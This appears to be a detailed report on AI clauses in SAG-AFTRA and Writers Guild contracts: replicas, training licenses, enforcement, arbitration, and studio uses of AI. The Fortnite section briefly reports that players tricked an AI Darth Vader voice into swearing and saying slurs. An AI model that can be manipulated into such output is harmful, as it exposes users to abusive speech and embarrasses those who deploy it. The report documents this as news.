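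The union had wanted more detail, asking in March for copies of the character's lines and in May for a description of what the character did, because a line count does not show whether the company stayed within the performer's consent. For example, an actor who agreed to voice a friendly shopkeeper might learn from the report only that "the shopkeeper" spoke 900 lines. The final offer also let the company report a negotiated fee without saying how much material it had generated in return. The union also sought a yearly count of live lines, which would have given it figures to use when the contract expires in October 2028.

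### Audio commercials

A separate audio contract covers radio and streaming advertisements. SAG-AFTRA (2025) signed its current terms with the Joint Policy Committee on May 8, 2025. The contract defines a digital replica as a computer program that a company makes "in whole or in part" from a performer's voice or performance and that can generate new voice performances. The definition does not require the performer's voice to be recognizable, so an actor whose voice is one of three in a blend would appear to qualify, though the same actor might have no claim against a game company. The rules apply even if the original recordings did not come from union commercials.

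An advertiser that uses a replica in place of the performer owes one and a half session fees for each commercial, regardless of the number of lines, plus the usual use fees. One session fee per commercial can count toward the use fees where the contract allows it.

As in film, an advertiser owes no extra session pay if the performer's existing pay would have covered the replaced work, such as new lines the performer could have recorded in a session the company had already paid for.

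Advertisers could accept this price more easily than game companies because they already paid for each commercial and each period of use, so the contract did not need a new way to count words. Paying for each commercial works less well when a company produces hundreds of small variations, so the parties kept a separate SAG-AFTRA waiver for "dynamic" audio advertisements, which change automatically with the listener's location, the weather or the time of day. Under the waiver, a company pays $550 for an hour's recording session and may create a voice replica with the performer's written consent. The waiver lasts until March 31, 2028, when the contract expires.

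The audio contract's rules on keeping replica files go further than those in the final games offer. Advertisers may keep a replica while they are entitled to use the commercial, up to a maximum of 24 months unless the performer agrees to longer. They must then delete every copy, except in finished commercials, and confirm the deletion in writing within 90 days. If they never make a commercial with the replica, they may keep it for 24 months from the date of consent.

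Consent is broader in one respect, because an advertiser's request to use a replica can include commercials for which it has not yet hired the performer. These must be for the same advertiser and product line, and production must start while the advertiser can still use the original commercial. The performer receives payment for each new commercial. The advertiser needs explicit permission to change the performer's physical traits or to generate anything that a reasonable person might find offensive. Consent to new performances stops during a strike, and the performer can ask for a copy of any commercial that used the replica.

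### Television animation

The union's 2024 contract introduced AI rules for television animation. These rules matter more to voice actors than the live-action rules because a cartoon character rarely sounds like the person playing it. In 2025 the union told game actors that the animation agreement let performers use contracts and other business records to show that a replica was connected to them. The rules would therefore still apply if a company copied a character's high-pitched voice and the actor's own voice was deep. Game actors asked for the same provision but did not get it.

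The TV animation agreements that SAG-AFTRA members ratified in October 2026 keep their animation-specific provisions and add the AI improvements from the 2026 film and television contracts, according to *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* (Lang, 2026). Those improvements, such as the minimum fee for independently created replicas, could be worth more to voice actors than to screen actors, because a company needs only recordings to copy a voice.

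The start date of the live-action rule on consent to foreign-language dubbing depends on when principal photography begins. An animated series has no principal photography, so the date will need interpretation if the animation agreements adopt the rule unchanged. The rule would be a real gain for performers whose characters appear in many countries. It would also protect some of the foreign actors who now dub those characters, but only when the original actor refuses consent, and the foreign actors have no say in that decision.

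The film and television rule on prompts would be of little use in animation. It applies only to prompts that name both a performer and a facial feature, and a user can prompt a system to imitate an actor's voice without mentioning the actor's face. Voice actors depend instead on the replica rules and the provisions that the parties wrote for animation.

Ray reported that members approved the two animation agreements with 94.5% in favor. The agreements also include raises of 3% a year and higher streaming residuals.

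### Small parts and the pressure to agree

Voice actors were already worried about AI before the games strike. When the union signed a contract with a voice-cloning company in January 2024, some feared that AI would leave work only for the most popular performers, according to the news site TechYes. Chris Hackney, who voiced Rauru in *The Legend of Zelda: Tears of the Kingdom*, wrote, "I want to ACT." Paying actors for replicas does not resolve that objection, because they may want the work itself. Actors who seldom get into a studio also lose the practice and contacts that lead to larger roles.

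The games settlement protects actors in small parts from being replaced by cheap replicas, but not by generated voices that copy no identifiable person. A company that needs a guard to shout two warnings saves nothing on minimum pay by using an actor's replica, but it may save the whole fee by using a generated voice. The commercials contract sets a price for using synthetic performers, whereas the final games offer only acknowledged that human performance mattered and that generative AI could affect employment. The union had not asked for a price. It told members that leaving such characters alone was "a very large accommodation," and argued that they did not take control or value from a particular performer's work. That principle is consistent for regulating copies, but it does not help actors who lose work to generated voices.

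Lower rates for some replicas could add to voice actors' losses. Davis+Gilbert expects more game producers to consider AI because they can negotiate the price of an independently created replica. Lesser-known actors have the most to lose, since they may have to accept whatever price a company offers.

Game companies, like film producers, can ask for consent when they hire an actor. The audio contract is unusually explicit about what a performer may lose by refusing. If an advertiser first asks to make a replica on the day of recording and the performer refuses in good faith, the advertiser may dismiss the performer but must pay for that day. That pay makes it easier to refuse, though the performer still loses the use fees.

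SAG-AFTRA defended the games deal by pointing to how hard the companies had resisted and how easily AI fits into games. In its June 2025 message to members, the union said it had "fought as hard as possible" for the protections, according to Slator. In its ratification statement, included in ISA's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Interactive Media Agreement After 320-Day Video Game Strike*, it promised to keep building on them as companies' uses of the technology settled. The union was more confident about commercials, telling members in *Member Message Important Commercials Contracts Voting Information* that replicas had "a broad definition, protective rules and a fair price tag." The games contract has a narrower definition and a price that stops rising once the speech is live, so game voice actors have more to ask for in 2028.

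## Training AI on scripts and performances

Developers train software to write scenes or imitate performances by running it on an enormous number of examples and adjusting it until it can produce similar material. The rules on scripts, replicas and synthetic performers mostly govern what the trained software produces. They give writers and actors no claim when a developer trains software on their old work, even if the software later competes with them.

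### What the 2023 contracts left open

The Writers Guild entered the 2023 talks asking for a ban on training AI with covered writing. It instead got paragraph F of Article 72, which appears in the WGA memorandum. There the parties call the law on generative AI "uncertain and rapidly developing," and each side reserves its rights on anything the article does not expressly address. As an example, they say that a writer who has kept certain reserved rights, or the guild on that writer's behalf, may still argue that training on the writer's material falls within those rights and that the law does not otherwise permit it.

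This preserves an argument but does not strengthen it. A studio that trained a model on its scripts the day after ratification would have broken no rule in Article 72, and the guild would have needed another legal ground to stop it.

In SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), the producers agreed to meet regularly with the union to discuss "appropriate remuneration, if any," for training AI on footage and sound recorded under the current contracts or earlier ones. The agreement covered only training meant to create synthetic performers for new films and programs. The producers did not have to discuss, for example, training software on actors' performances so that it could write dialogue.

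According to SAG-AFTRA's *Instagram Live Q & A on AI*, no Hollywood guild won the right to require consent for training that year, and the directors' contract did not mention training. SAG-AFTRA told members that it had kept the same legal rights as the writers, although its contract did not spell them out. It planned to return to the question if the courts and the Copyright Office found that training required consent. It also warned that AI involves both mandatory and voluntary subjects of bargaining, and that nobody yet knew where the line between them was.

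### Who owns the material

Both unions were in a weak position because their members usually don't own the work. Written By, the Writers Guild's magazine, acknowledges that the companies hold the copyright in the scripts. The companies also own the footage of actors, and residuals are an exception SAG-AFTRA won through bargaining. Without a similar exception for training, a studio can train a model on its own films or sell that right to somebody else.

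In television, Article 16.B of the MBA reserves to writers any rights the company did not specifically acquire. A contract from 1995 would not have mentioned AI, so the creator of a series from that year could argue that the right to train on the scripts never passed to the studio. The studio would probably answer that training is an ordinary use of a copyright it owns. The argument would not help writers without reserved rights, or actors, who have no equivalent rights. It also fails if copyright law lets developers train on scripts without anyone's permission.

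### The guild's letter and the studios' lawsuits

On December 11, 2024, the Writers Guild of America (WGA) wrote to the heads of Warner Bros. Discovery, Disney, Paramount Global, NBCUniversal, Sony, Netflix and Amazon MGM Studios. The guild cited a report in The Atlantic that Apple, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and others had used a training dataset containing dialogue from more than 53,000 films and 85,000 television episodes. It wrote that the studios had "done nothing to stop this theft," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Writers Guild demands studios stop tech companies from training AI* (2024). The studios declined to comment or did not respond.

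The 2023 contract has no specific protection against training, as TheWrap's *WGA Calls on Studios to Take ‘Immediate Legal Action’ on AI Companies* pointed out, so the guild relied on older provisions. It argued that under Article 50 the studios hold some writers' reserved rights "in trust" and must defend them. Even if the guild is right, that duty alone would require a studio to protect the work, but not to pay the writer if the studio succeeds.

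Studios began suing AI companies in June 2025, when Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney. Warner Bros. Discovery sued Midjourney too in September, and the three studios then sued MiniMax, a Chinese company that offers a video generator. Disney also sent Google a cease-and-desist letter alleging large-scale infringement, and the guild praised the letter, according to Laughing Place's *Disney and OpenAI*. The guild's own earlier letter may have added some pressure, but the studios already had a strong reason to sue, since the software was producing recognizable pictures of their characters.

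The generated images also limit how much the lawsuits can help writers. The studios object both to the copying of their films for training and to the images that users can generate. They could win on the images alone, without any ruling on training, and they would receive the damages. They could also settle by selling the AI company a license. Article 72 does not entitle writers to a share of the damages or the license fee.

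### The New York Times case

The unions have since put their arguments to a court in Manhattan, where The New York Times is suing Microsoft and OpenAI over the training of the models behind ChatGPT. The case doesn't involve scripts or studios. The main dispute is about fair use, the rule that lets people copy protected work without permission for some purposes. Courts consider, among other things, how different the new use is and how much it harms the market for the original.

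The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) sided with OpenAI in a filing on September 1, 2026, arguing that training on copyrighted material does not in itself violate copyright law. The brief is only advisory, but it appears to be the government's first in this wave of cases, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler explains that the government wants courts to judge training separately from what the software later shows the public. Under that approach, a studio could still sue over a generated image of its character, but a writer whose scripts were used only to train the model would have little basis for a claim.

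Three days later, book authors with a related case before the same judge asked him to reject the fair use defense and rule that OpenAI and Microsoft had infringed their copyrights, as the Authors Guild (2026) reported. The two companies filed motions of their own.

On October 29, SAG-AFTRA, both branches of the Writers Guild, the directors' guild and the American Federation of Musicians filed a brief supporting the newspaper. According to the WGA, the brief described how AI companies had harmed the unions' members by using their scripts, programs and music without consent. The next day, the Writers Guild joined the AI Coalition for Data Integrity and other groups in a second brief on what the case would mean for other rights holders.

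The emphasis on harm makes sense given a June 2025 ruling by Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in San Francisco. He ruled for Meta against a group of book authors but suggested that other plaintiffs might win by showing that AI-generated works would flood the market for human ones. Writers and actors compete directly with such works, so they may be better able than most copyright owners to describe the harm.

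Whether courts find that training is fair use will affect the Hollywood contracts, because a studio can sell a training license only to a developer that needs or wants one. If training is fair use, developers might pay mainly for material they cannot get elsewhere, such as unproduced scripts or unedited footage. If it is not, the studios' libraries will become much more valuable, and the unions will want a share. Article 72 does not provide for reopening negotiations if the courts decide the question before 2030.

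### The duty to give notice

In 2026 the writers and the actors obtained nearly identical clauses on training. According to the Association of Talent Agents, a producer must notify SAG-AFTRA in writing when it grants a license that meets these conditions:

- The license goes to a third party that is not affiliated with the producer.
- The producer receives compensation.
- The license covers performances in footage or sound produced under the film and television contracts.
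- Its purpose is to train a public-facing, commercially available generative AI system.

If the union asks, the producer must meet to discuss a training license, including "remuneration, if any," under suitable confidentiality agreements. Unlike with a synthetic performer, the producer does not have to bargain over the license.

Neither union can veto a license, and neither clause guarantees anyone a payment. If a studio licensed 500 films to an outside AI company for $50 million, SAG-AFTRA would receive a letter and could ask for a meeting. It might propose that the casts share 10%, or $5 million, but the studio could refuse and the license would stay in force.

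The writers' clause requires notice if a company "grants" a license but sets no deadline, so the notice might arrive after training has begun. The notice goes to the guild, not to individual writers, and a confidentiality agreement might prevent the guild from telling them much about the deal.

The guild and the studios may also disagree about what the clause covers. The WGA summary for members includes licenses for "the produced projects based on those scripts." The memorandum, which takes precedence, refers only to "literary material." A studio that licenses finished episodes with their subtitles might argue that it has licensed recordings and owes the guild no notice. The guild could reply that the dialogue in an episode is the script. The guild's reading seems better because the clause is meant to alert writers when someone pays to train on their words, though the law firm Jackson Lewis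 repeats the narrower phrase in its account of the contract.

It is also unclear whether the notice duty covers older scripts. The memorandum refers to literary material "covered by this Agreement," and the WGA contract generally applies its terms on minimum pay and rights only to work commissioned on or after May 2, 2026. By contrast, paragraph B of Article 72 refers to "this or any prior MBA," so the parties knew how to include older work. A studio could argue that it may license a 1990s sitcom without telling the guild. If an arbitrator agreed, the clause would not cover most of what a developer would want to buy. The guild could answer that the 2026 contract carries forward the existing agreement and that a notice duty isn't a term about pay or rights.

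### Training without notice

The table applies the two clauses to several kinds of training. It assumes that the scripts and performances are recent enough to be covered.

| Training use | Notice to the WGA | Notice to SAG-AFTRA |
|---|---|---|
| An outside company pays for finished films to train a public video generator | Open to dispute | Yes |
| An outside company pays for unproduced scripts to train a public chatbot | Yes | No |
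| A studio trains its own model | No | No |
| A studio licenses its library to a sister company | No | No |
| An outside company trains a private model for one studio | No | No |
| A studio supplies material for free | No | No |
| An AI company copies material without permission | No | No |

The exception for affiliates matters because some studios belong to companies that develop AI. The list of employers attached to the writers' memorandum includes Amazon Studios LLC and Apple Development LLC. Amazon could train a public chatbot on its own studio's scripts without notifying the guild, while Disney would have to give notice if it sold Amazon the right to train on Disney's scripts.

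Private models are another large gap in the 2026 clauses. In 2024 Lionsgate agreed to let the AI company Runway train a model on its library for the studio's own use. The clauses would not cover a deal like that, because the public cannot use the model. A studio that accepted free software instead of cash might also claim it had received no compensation, although that would strain the meaning of the word.

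The clauses cannot reveal unlicensed copying. A journalist exposed the dataset behind the guild's 2024 letter, and a notice duty would not have revealed it sooner. The guild has therefore supported bills in Congress and California that would make developers disclose their training data.

The unions have other ways to ask about these uses. Each studio must meet with them twice a year, on request, to discuss its use of AI in film development and production. The 2026 writers' memorandum also preserves the guild's right under federal labor law to seek information it needs to enforce Article 72. But the companies added a sentence preserving their own rights under the same law, so they can still argue that a training license is a business decision they don't have to bargain over.

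The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* (2026) concluded that licensing writers' work for training would become "slightly more onerous" for studios. That is a fair assessment of the money involved, but the notices could matter more at the next negotiation, because they would show the unions that buyers exist, and the meetings might reveal what those buyers pay.

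### Why there is no payment

Writers also urgently needed more money for their health fund in 2026. The guild's negotiators accepted a four-year contract to get it, according to WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* (2026), and the guild expects the changes to bring the fund at least $321 million more over the term. The guild could have held out for payment for AI training as well, but it would probably have had to accept less health money or risk another strike.

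The studios own the material, so their resistance to paying for training is easy to understand. Payment would amount to a new residual, which the unions could try to raise at every renewal. A rate set in 2026 would also have committed the studios before the courts had decided whether developers need licenses at all. Some studios may also want to train their own tools without owing anything for it.

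Advertisers have been more willing to accept limits. SAG-AFTRA (2025) announced that its commercials contracts contained the union's first restrictions on using performers' work to train generative AI. The advertisers were probably giving up less, since an old commercial is rarely worth as much as an old film.

### What a training payment might be worth

John Rogers, who co-chairs the guild's AI committee, told Written By that the union had spent years fighting for writers to share in the value of their work. If training is another form of reuse, like a rerun, payment for it is the largest issue the 2023 contracts left unresolved. The argument against payment is that each person would receive very little, and that by taking the money the unions would accept the studios' right to sell the work for training.

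The rough estimates in the table use a price from book publishing. In November 2024 HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 a book for a three-year training license, half of the $5,000 that the AI company would pay. The estimates assume that a script would also bring $5,000 from one buyer and that each script has one credited writer. The middle column gives writers half, the share HarperCollins offered. The last column gives them 1.2%, the share film writers receive when a film goes to television or streaming.

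| Licensed work | Writers receive half | Writers receive 1.2% |
|---|---|---|
| One film | $2,500 | $60 |
| Twenty television episodes | $50,000 | $1,200 |
| All 138,000 titles in the dataset that the guild cited | $345 million | $8.28 million |

For comparison, one hour-long Netflix episode earns its writers $89,370 in streaming residuals over three years. An actor would receive less than a writer, because a cast of twenty splitting $2,500 would get $125 each.

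The real price could be very different. A developer might pay far more for a hit series than for an ordinary book, and several developers might license the same library. Developers might also pay nothing if courts decide training is fair use. The dataset surely includes many titles made outside the union contracts, so the totals in the last row are too high for the guild's members alone.

The estimate supports the claim that most individuals would receive little, but it doesn't show that the total would be trivial. At half the fee, the total exceeds what the guild expects the 2026 contract to add to the health fund. The studios could pay it straight into that fund, as advertisers already do with payments for synthetic performers, without anyone having to work out how much each script had influenced a model. At 1.2%, the total would hardly be worth a strike, so the unions would need to fight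 at least as hard over the percentage as over the right to be paid.

The objection of principle is stronger for writers who want nobody to train on their scripts, because payment would not prevent training. But refusing the money would not stop a studio that owns the copyright. A right of consent would, though the studios would probably resist it much harder than a fee. The unions could ask for payment while reserving the claim that training also requires consent, much as paragraph F reserves that claim now. But a studio or developer could later cite a low agreed rate as evidence that the right was worth little.

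## Finding and proving a breach

Suppose a studio executive sends a writer a finished screenplay, says that a colleague wrote it, and pays her the minimum fee to rewrite it. In fact, a chatbot produced it. Under Article 72, the studio should have disclosed this and paid her as the first writer, so it owes her another $80,747, plus $22,407 in contributions to the benefit funds. But she doesn't know that, because the studio also broke the disclosure rule. To recover the money, the Writers Guild has to hear about the script and find evidence of where it came from.

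### How a union would find out

The contracts rely heavily on companies to tell the people affected when they use AI. A studio must disclose AI text to the writer who receives it, and a producer must get a performer's separately signed consent before a scan. These records are useful in a dispute, but a company that hides its use of AI doesn't create them. The problem is worse for actors now that a producer can build a replica from footage it has already shot, because an actor who was never scanned might learn of the copy only by watching the film.

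Some information goes directly to the unions. Producers must notify SAG-AFTRA if they want to use a synthetic performer, and both unions receive notice of certain training licenses. SAG-AFTRA's 2023 memorandum also requires producers to report each performer's pay, up to a limit that it raised from $500,000 to $1 million. Replica pay counts as wages, so it should appear in these reports, but the clause does not require producers to list it separately. A report of $4,170 could therefore cover five days of an actor's work at $834 a day, or one day of her work and four days of pay for the use of her replica.

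The unions can also ask questions at their twice-yearly meetings with each company about AI, which under the actors' clause may cover efforts to reduce bias. Neither clause gives the union a right to inspect scripts or software records, so it could hear an honest account of company policy without learning that an executive had ignored it. The meetings are subject to confidentiality agreements, which may make a studio more willing to discuss a film in development but could also prevent the union from warning its members about what it hears.

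*AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, an article from Jackson Lewis, a law firm that represents employers, connects the unions' 2026 demands to "the transparency needed to enforce contractual rights." It reports that the directors' new contract adds transparency obligations for generative AI use and training licenses.

The remaining source of evidence is tips from members. The WGA asks writers to contact its research and public policy department if a company has asked them to use AI or given them AI-generated material. Its AI advisory committee also collects writers' experiences through an online form. Tips can expose a use that the company never disclosed, but the writer has to suspect it and then report a company that might otherwise hire her again. An executive's assistant may know much more about the script but have even less reason to speak.

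By 2025 the guild had met individually with every major studio. Written By reported that the guild had seen no evidence that studios were using AI to generate written material or assigning writers to work with it. This deserves some weight because the guild would have had good reason to publicize a violation. But its information came largely from the companies and its members, and neither would reliably reveal an AI-generated script that a studio had passed off as a person's work.

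### Getting the records

If the guild suspects a breach, it can use its right under federal labor law to demand the information it needs to enforce the contract. The Supreme Court explained that right in *NLRB v. Acme Industrial* in 1967. A union had noticed machinery leaving a factory and asked where it was going, because the contract protected workers when the company moved or subcontracted their work. The company said it had done nothing wrong and refused to answer. The Court upheld the labor board's order to supply the information, although no arbitrator had yet decided whether the company had broken the contract. The union only had to show that the information was probably relevant.

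Under that standard, the guild could ask who wrote the screenplay, when the studio created the file and whether anyone had used an AI service on the project. The writer's account would give the guild a specific reason to ask. The studio could much more easily resist a demand for every prompt typed there over the past year.

The studio could also object that the records were confidential. In *Detroit Edison v. NLRB* (1979), the Court held that a union was not automatically entitled to an employer's confidential aptitude tests, even though they were relevant to a grievance. A studio might therefore offer a redacted file or let the guild's lawyers read the file without keeping a copy. If the studio refused altogether, the guild could file an unfair labor practice charge, but the case might take months. Article 72 does not require companies to keep prompts or early drafts, so the records might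 no longer exist by then.

### Who has to prove what

The AI sections of the 2023 contracts do not specify who has the burden of proof. In labor arbitration, the union normally has to show that the employer more likely than not broke the contract. In this example, the guild would have to prove that AI produced the screenplay.

Software that claims to detect AI writing would be weak evidence by itself. Suppose studios hand writers 1,000 scripts, 40 of them produced by AI. A detector that catches 90% of the AI scripts and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 36 AI scripts and 48 human ones, so a flagged script is more likely to have been written by a person. A different mix of scripts would change the result, but an arbitrator would have no reliable way to know the mix. Editing makes detection harder, because an executive who rewrites a few pages of an AI script mixes human and AI text.

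Ordinary evidence would probably be more persuasive. The studio's file might show that 110 pages appeared in one minute, or the supposed author might be unable to explain the plot. An executive might have mentioned the chatbot in an email. If the studio had relevant records and refused to produce them, the arbitrator might infer that they would have hurt its case.

An actor has some advantages over a writer in proving a breach. She can testify that she never spoke a line, and the union can compare the film with the sound recorded on set. If the producer used a replica in a new scene, it should have a form she signed. Without that form, the producer would have to rely on an exception, such as the one for footage that remains substantially as scripted. Under the 2026 contract, it would then have to show that the actor had received the script by the last day she performed the scene, which a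 dated email could prove.

Synthetic performers are the main exception to the usual burden of proof. According to the Association of Talent Agents' summary of the 2026 contract, producers "must demonstrate" a synthetic's "significant additional value." The union would still have to show that the character was a synthetic in a human role, which could be difficult if the producer described it as a replica or a visual effect.

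The table gives the evidence that would probably matter most for each kind of breach.

| Suspected breach | Who should receive information under the contract | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A studio passes off an AI script as human work | The writer | File history, emails, testimony |
| A producer uses a replica without consent | The performer | Missing consent form, original footage and sound |
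| A producer pays for too few replica days | The performer, through payment | Production schedule, comparable scenes |
| A producer uses a synthetic without notice | The union | The finished film, casting and effects records |
| A game company generates more lines than it paid for | The performer, through the usage report | The game's dialogue files |

### What an arbitrator can award

Under the 2023 actors' contract, claims over replicas, digital alterations and synthetic performers must go to arbitration. The contract limits the remedies to "monetary damages," and a separate clause does the same for background actors. An arbitrator therefore cannot stop a film's release or order the producer to cut a scene or delete a replica. An actor might have a separate claim under state law over the use of her likeness, but a court would first have to decide whether the dispute belonged in arbitration.

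An arbitrator can remedy underpayment by awarding the missing wages and the benefit contributions on them, but money is a poor remedy for missing consent. Suppose a producer pays an actor the correct daily rate but uses her replica in a torture scene that she would have refused to film. She has lost no wages. The arbitrator could try to estimate what she would have charged for the scene, but no such figure exists if she would have refused at any price. The contract provides no formula for this loss, and paying her would not remove the scene from the film.

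Article 72 of the writers' contract has no remedy clause of its own and does not limit an arbitrator to money. Disputes fall under the contract's general procedures. For the screenwriter in the example, the obvious award would be the $80,747 she should have received, plus the contributions. That would compensate her but do little to deter the studio, which would have paid the same amount if it had told the truth. The deterrent would have to come from legal costs, bad publicity and the anger of writers the studio wanted to hire again.

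The looser 2026 wording on synthetics lets SAG-AFTRA seek more than the lost wage if a producer breaks any of the new commitments, including the schedule for notice and bargaining. This could matter a great deal when a producer hides a synthetic, because the union could seek damages for the missing notice without winning an argument about whether the character improved the film.

The talent agents' summary mentions the looser wording only for synthetics. In a replica case, a producer might argue that if the parties had to remove a limit for synthetics, the limit must still apply to replicas. The union could reply that the 2023 clause restricts awards to money but sets no maximum amount. The union's reading fits the words better, though an arbitrator could still start from the lost wage.

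Crabtree-Ireland argued to TheWrap that the risk of arbitration deters studios. That argument is weaker for secret uses of synthetics, because a studio that expects nobody to notice has little reason to fear arbitration.

### When a union can go to the labor board

An arbitrator decides whether a company broke the contract, while the National Labor Relations Board decides whether it broke federal law. A union can file a charge with the Board if an employer withholds relevant information, or if it changes pay or working conditions without giving the union notice and a chance to bargain. A charge is most useful when the contract has expired or does not cover the change. If the dispute depends on what the contract means, the Board often leaves it to an arbitrator.

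The union generally has six months to file. If the employer concealed the change, the period usually starts when the union knew or should have known about it. The Board can order an employer to bargain, restore earlier conditions and compensate workers for their losses. It cannot fine the employer or write the terms of a new contract.

### Darth Vader in *Fortnite*

The best-known AI charge in entertainment concerned a use that the company did not try to hide. In May 2025 Epic Games added a Darth Vader character to its online game *Fortnite* that used AI to answer players aloud in the voice of James Earl Jones. Jones, who died in 2024, had given Disney permission to preserve his voice with AI, according to Gaming Amigos. PC Gamer's *SAG-AFTRA files unfair labor practice complaint against Epic* reports that players soon tricked Vader into swearing and saying slurs, and Epic had to issue a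 fix.

SAG-AFTRA filed its charge on May 19 against Llama Productions, an Epic subsidiary that had signed the union's games contract. The form lists 26 workers. The union alleged that within the previous six months Llama had replaced work covered by the union with AI-generated voices, without giving notice or an opportunity to bargain. It cited Section 8(a)(5) of the National Labor Relations Act, which prohibits an employer from refusing to bargain, and Section 8(a)(1), which prohibits interference with workers' rights.

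SAG-AFTRA did not object to Jones's decision to license his voice, and in a public statement it celebrated the right of members and their estates to control their replicas. It complained on behalf of other actors, who had previously been paid to match Vader's "iconic rhythm and tone in video games" and for whom Jones could not bargain. Proskauer's *SAG-AFTRA Strikes Back*, from a law firm that represents employers, likewise describes the dispute as mainly about the process rather than the technology.

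A charge suited the dispute because the union had no AI clause to take to arbitration. The old games contract had expired, and the union was still on strike over its replacement. After a contract expires, an employer generally must keep the existing terms in place until the parties reach a new agreement or a deadlock. Llama might have answered that the old terms never guaranteed this role to a human, or that a company may use other means to keep operating during a strike.

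The charge seems to have ended without a ruling. Gaming Amigos reported at the end of July that the union had dropped it, and suggested that this was connected to the new games contract, which members had ratified earlier that month. The evidence is weak because the site relied on social media posts rather than a statement from either side. The explanation is still plausible, since the new contract set a price and consent rules for live speech, and an order to bargain would have added little.

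If the report is right, the Board never decided whether a company must bargain before it replaces imitators with a licensed voice. Epic has since extended the technology. Carcasole's April 2026 update to *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite* describes Conversations, a feature that lets people who build their own *Fortnite* games add AI characters that talk with players. Many of these creators may have no union contract, and it is unclear whether SAG-AFTRA could hold Llama responsible for the voices they choose.

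### Disputes that stay private

A Hollywood arbitration over AI could attract little attention, because the hearings are private and the parties can settle before one begins. A studio that had used a replica without consent might pay the actor and ask her to keep the settlement confidential. A lack of published rulings would therefore not show whether studios had obeyed the rules. Violations could remain undiscovered or end in private settlements, but studios might also be following the rules or using AI mostly for work that the rules allow.

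### The Politico arbitration

One public example of an AI clause that went through arbitration comes from journalism. The PEN Guild, which represents journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News, ratified its first contract in 2024. The contract requires 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before the company introduces AI tools that materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). Any AI used in newsgathering must also meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

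The dispute concerned two products. Live Summaries posted AI-generated coverage of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate near the top of Politico's homepage, with no human editing. Capitol AI Report-Builder produced 500-word reports for paying subscribers, with headlines and citations to journalists' work, also without editorial review. The union first filed grievances in August 2024, but Politico used the summaries again for the debate that October.

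The hearing took place on July 11, 2025, according to Roush (2025), in *Politico/E&E News reporters go to arbitration over AI*. The arbitrator ruled for the union on November 26, about fifteen months after the first grievances. He found that Politico had not given the required notice or a chance to bargain over either product. He also found that the summaries contained factual errors that Politico had not corrected, and that the reports contained "glaring errors" that would not have met newsroom standards. This account comes from the winning union, and Ponsford (2025), in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*, also attributes the findings to the union.

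The journalists had much better evidence than a screenwriter who suspects that AI wrote a script would have. Politico had published the AI text under a product name, so the union did not have to prove that AI had written it, and anyone could check it for mistakes. The contract also gave the arbitrator standards to apply, including a fixed notice period and Politico's own ethical rules. Hollywood's writers have neither a notice period for AI-generated scripts nor a rule that a person must review them.

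After the ruling, the two sides negotiated over the remedy for months. By May 2026 Politico had agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. Because this was a settlement, it does not show that the arbitrator could or would have ordered either step.

A studio could make a similar agreement with SAG-AFTRA, promising to remove a replica from a film or delete the file, because the limit on remedies binds only the arbitrator. But the union would have less leverage than the journalists may have had, because the studio would know that an arbitrator could only order it to pay money. If the case took fifteen months, the film might already have finished its run in theaters.

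## AI use and jobs since 2023, and the work the contracts do not cover

Because disputes over AI can stay private, the best public evidence of the contracts' effect comes from studios' disclosures about their use of AI and from employment figures. This evidence does not show that AI has replaced many writers or actors. It also doesn't show that the contracts prevented such replacement, because the uses that companies have described fall mostly outside the contracts' rules, and film and television work was already shrinking for other reasons.

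### How studios have used AI

In July 2025 Netflix's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, told investors that *The Eternaut*, an Argentine science-fiction series, had used generative AI to show a building collapsing in Buenos Aires. He said the work took a tenth of the time conventional effects would have needed. His estimate may be generous, since investors welcome lower costs. According to IBC, a trade publication, Netflix had never before used generative AI for visual effects in one of its series.

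Netflix described two more uses in its October 2025 letter to shareholders. The makers of the comedy *Happy Gilmore 2* combined generative AI with three-dimensional recordings to make characters look younger in a flashback. The producers of the Spanish series *Billionaires' Bunker* used AI tools before filming to try out costumes and sets.

Other companies have used AI on voices. Dávid Jancsó, the editor of *The Brutalist*, said in January 2025 that the production had used voice software to correct its two leads' Hungarian pronunciation. Two months later, Amazon's Prime Video announced a test of AI-aided dubbing on twelve licensed films and series that it said would otherwise have had no dub. If so, the test took no work from voice actors, though cheap automatic dubbing could lead companies not to hire them for later titles.

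Studios also increasingly use predictive software such as Largo.ai to analyze screenplays and forecast box-office results, according to *Dream machine* (2026), a paper on AI in the creative industries. The makers of *Critterz*, an animated film supported by OpenAI, announced in September 2025 that they aimed to finish it in about nine months for less than $30 million. They still planned to use human screenwriters and voice actors.

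The table sets these uses beside the rules that would apply to a production under both unions' current contracts.

| Use of AI | Example | Rule for writers or actors |
|---|---|---|
| Effects shots without performers | *The Eternaut* | None |
| Costume and set ideas | *Billionaires' Bunker* | None |
| Making an actor look younger | *Happy Gilmore 2* | Consent, unless the change is routine or the scene stays substantially as scripted or performed |
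| Correcting pronunciation | *The Brutalist* | Probably none, for the same reason |
| Dubbing with the actor's own replica | None of the above | Consent, for productions that start filming from July 2027 |
| Script analysis | Largo.ai | None if the report stays inside the company |
| Drafting a script for a writer to rework | None of the above | Disclosure and a first writer's pay |
| A generated cast | None of the above | Notice, bargaining and the test of added value |

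The examples are mostly in areas where the two contracts have no rule or a weak one. One explanation is that the contracts worked, and studios turned to uses that needed no one's permission. But visual effects were also an obvious place to start, because studios already made them with software and a few seconds of a collapsing building are easier to generate than a convincing performance. The examples also depend on what companies choose to publicize, and after two strikes a studio would much rather publicize AI-generated effects than an AI-generated script.

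### Netflix's rules for its producers

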